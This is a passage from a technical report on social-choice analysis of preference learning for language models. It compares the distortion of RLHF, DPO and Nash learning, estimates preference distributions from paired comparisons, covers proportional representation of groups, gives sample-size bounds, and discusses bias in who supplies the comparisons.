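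For RLHF, the proof uses such an inequality twice, so the upper bound is the square of the limit, which is 5.5 when β = 4.6. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

### When the model must stay close to its starting point

Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its original behaviour, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original policy. Gölz and colleagues compare each method with the best policy within the same limit. Nash learning's guarantee still holds, because the proof requires only an equilibrium among the permitted policies, but RLHF can do far worse.

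For example, let β be 10. One user in 5,000 has utility 1 for answer b and 0 for a and c. Everyone else has utility 1 for c, 0.1 for a and 0 for b. The average utility of a is about 500 times that of b. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve c, which almost always wins. Answer b beats c in 2.45 of every 10,000 comparisons and a beats it in 2.23, so b gets a slightly higher reward than a. If the original model almost never produces c, and the limit leaves room only to shift probability between a and b, RLHF shifts it to b. The higher reward for b would do no harm if the model could switch to c.

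The table gives the distortion for large β:

| Method | No limit on change | With a limit on change |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | at least about β, at most about β²/4 | can grow exponentially in β |
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least about β/2 | at least about β/2 |

If the two answers in a pair are not independent draws, RLHF with a limit has no finite bound for any β. The example with β = 10 also requires the compared answers to differ greatly from the original model's. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can perform when the compared answers have the same distribution as the original model's, which is closer to what happens when developers collect comparisons of the model's own answers.

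These figures assume unlimited comparisons. With n users who make d comparisons each, the average utility that Nash learning guarantees falls by an amount of order

(1/β) √(log(mn) / (n × min(1, dμ²)))

plus a term that shrinks faster as n grows. Here μ is the probability of the rarest answer. If m answers are equally common, μ is 1/m, so the number of users needed for this term to reach a given size grows roughly like m²/d as long as d is below m². Going from 10 answers to 100 takes about 100 times as many users. The loss is an absolute amount of utility, so when even the best answer has a low average utility, the guarantee means little until n is very large.

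### Asking the same person twice

Ge and colleagues learn more from each comparison by assuming that preferences have a structure. An embedding represents each answer by a list φ of d numbers, which can be thought of as its features. Each voter has a type θ, a list of d weights for these features, scaled so that the squares of the weights add up to 1. The voter's utility for an answer is linear: the sum of each feature times its weight, written θ·φ. If q is the first answer's φ minus the second's, the voter picks the first answer when θ·q is positive. The pollster can choose pairs of answers for which q points in any direction.

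Finding the answer with the highest average utility then requires only the average type, because the average of θ·φ is the average type times φ. One comparison per voter is enough to find the average type. The pollster asks each voter about a random direction q and adds up the directions that get a yes. For a voter of type θ, the parts of these directions at right angles to θ cancel out on average, which leaves a multiple of θ. This multiple is about 0.4/√d for every voter, so dividing the sum by it and by the number of voters gives the average type.

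One comparison does not show how much voters differ. Suppose answers vary in only two features, detail and humour. In one population, half the voters want more detail, half want less, and humour hardly matters. A second population is split the same way over humour, and detail hardly matters. If tastes vary slightly and symmetrically around these types, so that nobody is exactly indifferent, every possible comparison splits both populations evenly.

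Two comparisons per voter tell the populations apart. Ask each person whether they prefer an answer with more detail and more humour to one with less of both, and then whether they prefer more detail with less humour to the reverse:

| | Detail divides voters | Humour divides voters |
|---|---|---|
| Result of any single comparison | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Utility of a very detailed answer | about 1 for half, about −1 for half | about 0 for all |
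| Voters who answer yes to both or no to both | nearly all | almost none |

The detailed answer has an average utility of 0 in both populations, but a developer who wants to avoid answers that many people hate would reject it in the first and could accept it in the second.

Two comparisons per voter are enough to identify the entire distribution of types. Ge and colleagues describe this distribution by its moments, the averages of products of the weights, such as the average of θ₁² or θ₁θ₂. A single comparison per voter reveals only how many more voters have a given type than the opposite type, whose weights all have the opposite sign. This determines the averages of odd powers, such as θ₁ and θ₁³, which change sign when the weights do. The averages of even powers require two answers from each voter. The pollster writes θ₁² as θ₁ × θ₁ and estimates one factor from each answer. Each estimate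 is very noisy but correct on average, and their product is also correct on average because the two questions are drawn independently. The same method works for θ₁⁴ = θ₁ × θ₁³ and all other even powers, and together the moments determine the distribution.

The pollster can then work out the share of voters who like each answer best, and so the plurality winner. This is possible because, in the linear model, the pollster can write new answers that are not candidates and learn about voters' types from their reactions. The impossibility result for plurality still applies if voters only compare the candidates with one another, because two comparisons involve at most four answers and so cannot in general reveal the plurality winner among five or more.

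A single graded question can also be enough. If voters say yes only when they prefer the first answer by more than some threshold, their responses identify the whole distribution for almost every threshold. In the example, about half of the first population strongly prefers a more detailed answer, but almost nobody in the second does. All voters must use the same threshold, and the pollster must control both the size and the direction of the difference between the answers. Ge and colleagues do not bound the number of voters this takes.

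### How many voters the linear model takes

Asking on the order of (d/ε²) log(1/δ) voters one question each is enough to estimate the average type to within ε with probability 1 − δ. Based on the variance of the estimate, the typical error with 100 features and T voters is about 17.7/√T, so about 31,000 voters reduce it to 0.1.

For the k-th moments, averages of products of k weights, the number of questions per voter matters a great deal. These are upper bounds, leaving out constant factors:

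| Questions per voter | Voters |
|---|---|
| k | (2π)ᵏ k d^⌈k/2⌉ log(d/δ)/ε² |
| 2 | k(d + 1)^(3k+2) log(d/δ)/ε² |

With ten features and k = 4, the factor in front of log(d/δ)/ε² is about 620,000 with four questions per voter and 1.5 × 10¹⁵ with two. Better methods may need far fewer voters, but so far the result that two questions identify everything applies only with unlimited data. In practice, two questions per voter are enough to estimate only the second moments, which takes a number of voters roughly proportional to d.

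With second moments, a developer can rank answers by their average utility minus α times the standard deviation of utility among voters. Halving the error that the guarantee permits takes 16 times as many voters, because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. A developer can also favour equal outcomes by maximising the average logarithm of utility. If the highest possible utility is three times the lowest, the first two moments determine this average to within 0.02.

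### Do the assumptions hold?

Ge and colleagues scale every type to the same length, which gives all voters equally strong feelings. This lets them identify average utility from one comparison per voter, which Gölz and colleagues prove is impossible in their own model. Suppose 60 per cent of voters gain 1 from a more detailed answer and 40 per cent lose 3. The true average is a loss of 0.6. After scaling, each voter gains or loses 1, so the estimate is a gain of 0.2, and the developer wrongly picks the more detailed answer.

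Linear utility is also a strong assumption. Someone who likes answers of medium length does not have a utility that is linear in length, although it may be linear if the embedding also includes the square of the length. Ge and colleagues base the assumption on the hypothesis that language models represent concepts as directions in their embeddings. They cite earlier work showing that linear rewards do not prevent ordinary RLHF from violating unanimous preferences, even when it has every voter's full ranking.

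Freely chosen comparisons are harder to arrange than the theory suggests. Someone has to write two answers whose differences across hundreds or thousands of features match the intended direction exactly. Existing datasets mostly contain pairs that a model happened to produce. If most of these pairs differ mainly in length, the sum of approved directions will lean towards length, regardless of what voters care about. Reweighting can correct this if every direction sometimes occurs. Ge and colleagues leave open what can be learned when some directions never occur.

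Real voters also make mistakes. The identification results still hold when voters follow a Bradley–Terry model, but the signal is weaker. With 100 features and answers that differ by a vector of length 1, a typical voter picks the better answer only about 52 per cent of the time. Estimating the average type then takes about 250 times as many voters as it would if they never made mistakes.

Estimating disagreement by asking each person two questions requires a record of which answers came from the same person, which many datasets leave out. It also requires the errors in the two answers to be independent. A person who misreads the instructions and answers both questions backwards looks just like someone with the opposite tastes, so the estimate will overstate disagreement.

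### The sizes of groups

A developer may want a chatbot to reflect the range of opinion instead of always giving the winning answer. The chatbot could give each answer with a probability equal to the share of people who like it best. Pairwise data are not enough to determine these shares, because populations with identical pairwise shares can have different first-choice shares.

Pairwise data do limit how many people can like each option best. Everyone who likes x best also prefers it to each rival, so this group cannot be larger than x's lowest share in any pairwise contest. In the report's first example, with 40, 35 and 25 voters, the limits are 40 per cent for a, 60 for b and 35 for c. At most 75 per cent can like a or c best, so at least 25 per cent must like b best, which is b's true share.

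Kim and colleagues give each answer a probability proportional to its limit. The limits add up to 135 per cent, so a gets 30 per cent, b 44 and c 26. No group's favourite gets less than 1/1.35, or 74 per cent, of the group's true share. The method reproduces the shares exactly when there are two answers, but the guarantee can be weak when there are many. If all contests among ten answers are tied, any one of them could still be the favourite of half the population, so no method can guarantee every group more than a fifth of its share.

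Such a policy cannot always pick the Condorcet winner, because it must leave some probability for the minority's favourite. Kim and colleagues add a setting that gradually shifts probability towards the answers with the highest limits. At the setting's extreme, the policy picks the maximin winner.

The method was tested on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, using 100,000 sampled comparisons. RLHF's recommendation beat a random film 78 per cent of the time but gave at least one group's favourite zero probability. The proportional policy beat a random film 60 per cent of the time and gave every group's favourite a probability equal to at least 49 per cent of that group's share.

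The evidence for language models is weaker. Kim and colleagues trained a small model on comparisons for two groups with shares of 80 and 20 per cent, but GPT-4.1 wrote the groups' answers and later classified the trained model's output. When the groups differed in preferred style, the worse-served group got 50 per cent of its share under their method and 38 per cent under DPO. When they differed in expertise, the figures were 14 and 13 per cent. These results are far below the perfect proportionality that the theory allows for two groups.

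### From sampled prompts to all prompts

Annotators see only a small sample of the prompts that a chatbot will receive. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) treats both people and issues as samples. Each data point is one random person's preference on one random issue, such as which of two answers to a prompt is better. The method then picks the permitted policy that agrees with the most data points.

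If the set is finite, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply as they do for full ballots. For a million policies, 3,501 data points are enough to estimate every policy's rate of agreement with the population to within 5 points at 95 per cent confidence. The chosen policy is then within 10 points of the best one. For infinite sets, Qiu uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension V, the largest number of issues on which the policies can produce every combination of yes-or-no decisions. A sample of order

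(V/ε²) (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

is enough. A rigid set of policies therefore needs few data points, while a flexible one can fit the sample without matching the population. The bound gives no usable number for a large language model, which can fit arbitrary decisions on a great many prompts.

A policy can also have a high rate of agreement while ignoring a minority. If the same 55 per cent of people are on the winning side of every issue, the policy that always follows them has the highest rate of agreement, and the other 45 per cent never get their way.

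When issues have three or more possible outcomes, larger samples cannot remove a further obstacle. Qiu adapts Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem to sampled data. If every combination of rankings is permitted, no method can, with a probability of error that falls exponentially as the sample grows, always do all of the following:

- respect unanimous preferences
- base its order of two outcomes only on how people rank those two
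- settle on an order whenever the population is not evenly split between them.

### Who compares the answers

Qiu's bounds and the guarantees of Gölz, Ge and their colleagues all assume that respondents are drawn at random from the population that matters. A company that aims to serve its users comes close to meeting this assumption if it shows pairs of answers to a random selection of them. Frequent users will appear more often, which is appropriate if the aim is to be useful for the average prompt. Gölz and colleagues interpret leaderboard data this way, as draws of a user together with a task.

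Hired annotators are different, because the developer selects them and tells them what to look for. Even among users, those who compare two answers may have different tastes from those who don't. A chatbot also affects people who never use it, such as the pupils of a teacher who plans lessons with it, and no sample of users includes them. Kim and colleagues' limits on group sizes apply to the people who supplied the comparisons, who may not resemble everyone else.

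Dey and colleagues showed for plurality that a large enough sample can overcome a bias smaller than the margin of victory, but many choices between answers are close. Suppose 55 per cent of the people affected prefer answer a to answer b, but those who prefer a are one fifth less likely than the others to become annotators. Then only 49.4 per cent of annotators prefer a, and collecting more comparisons from the same source does not help. A developer can weight the answers, as election pollsters do, only if the dataset records information about who made each choice.
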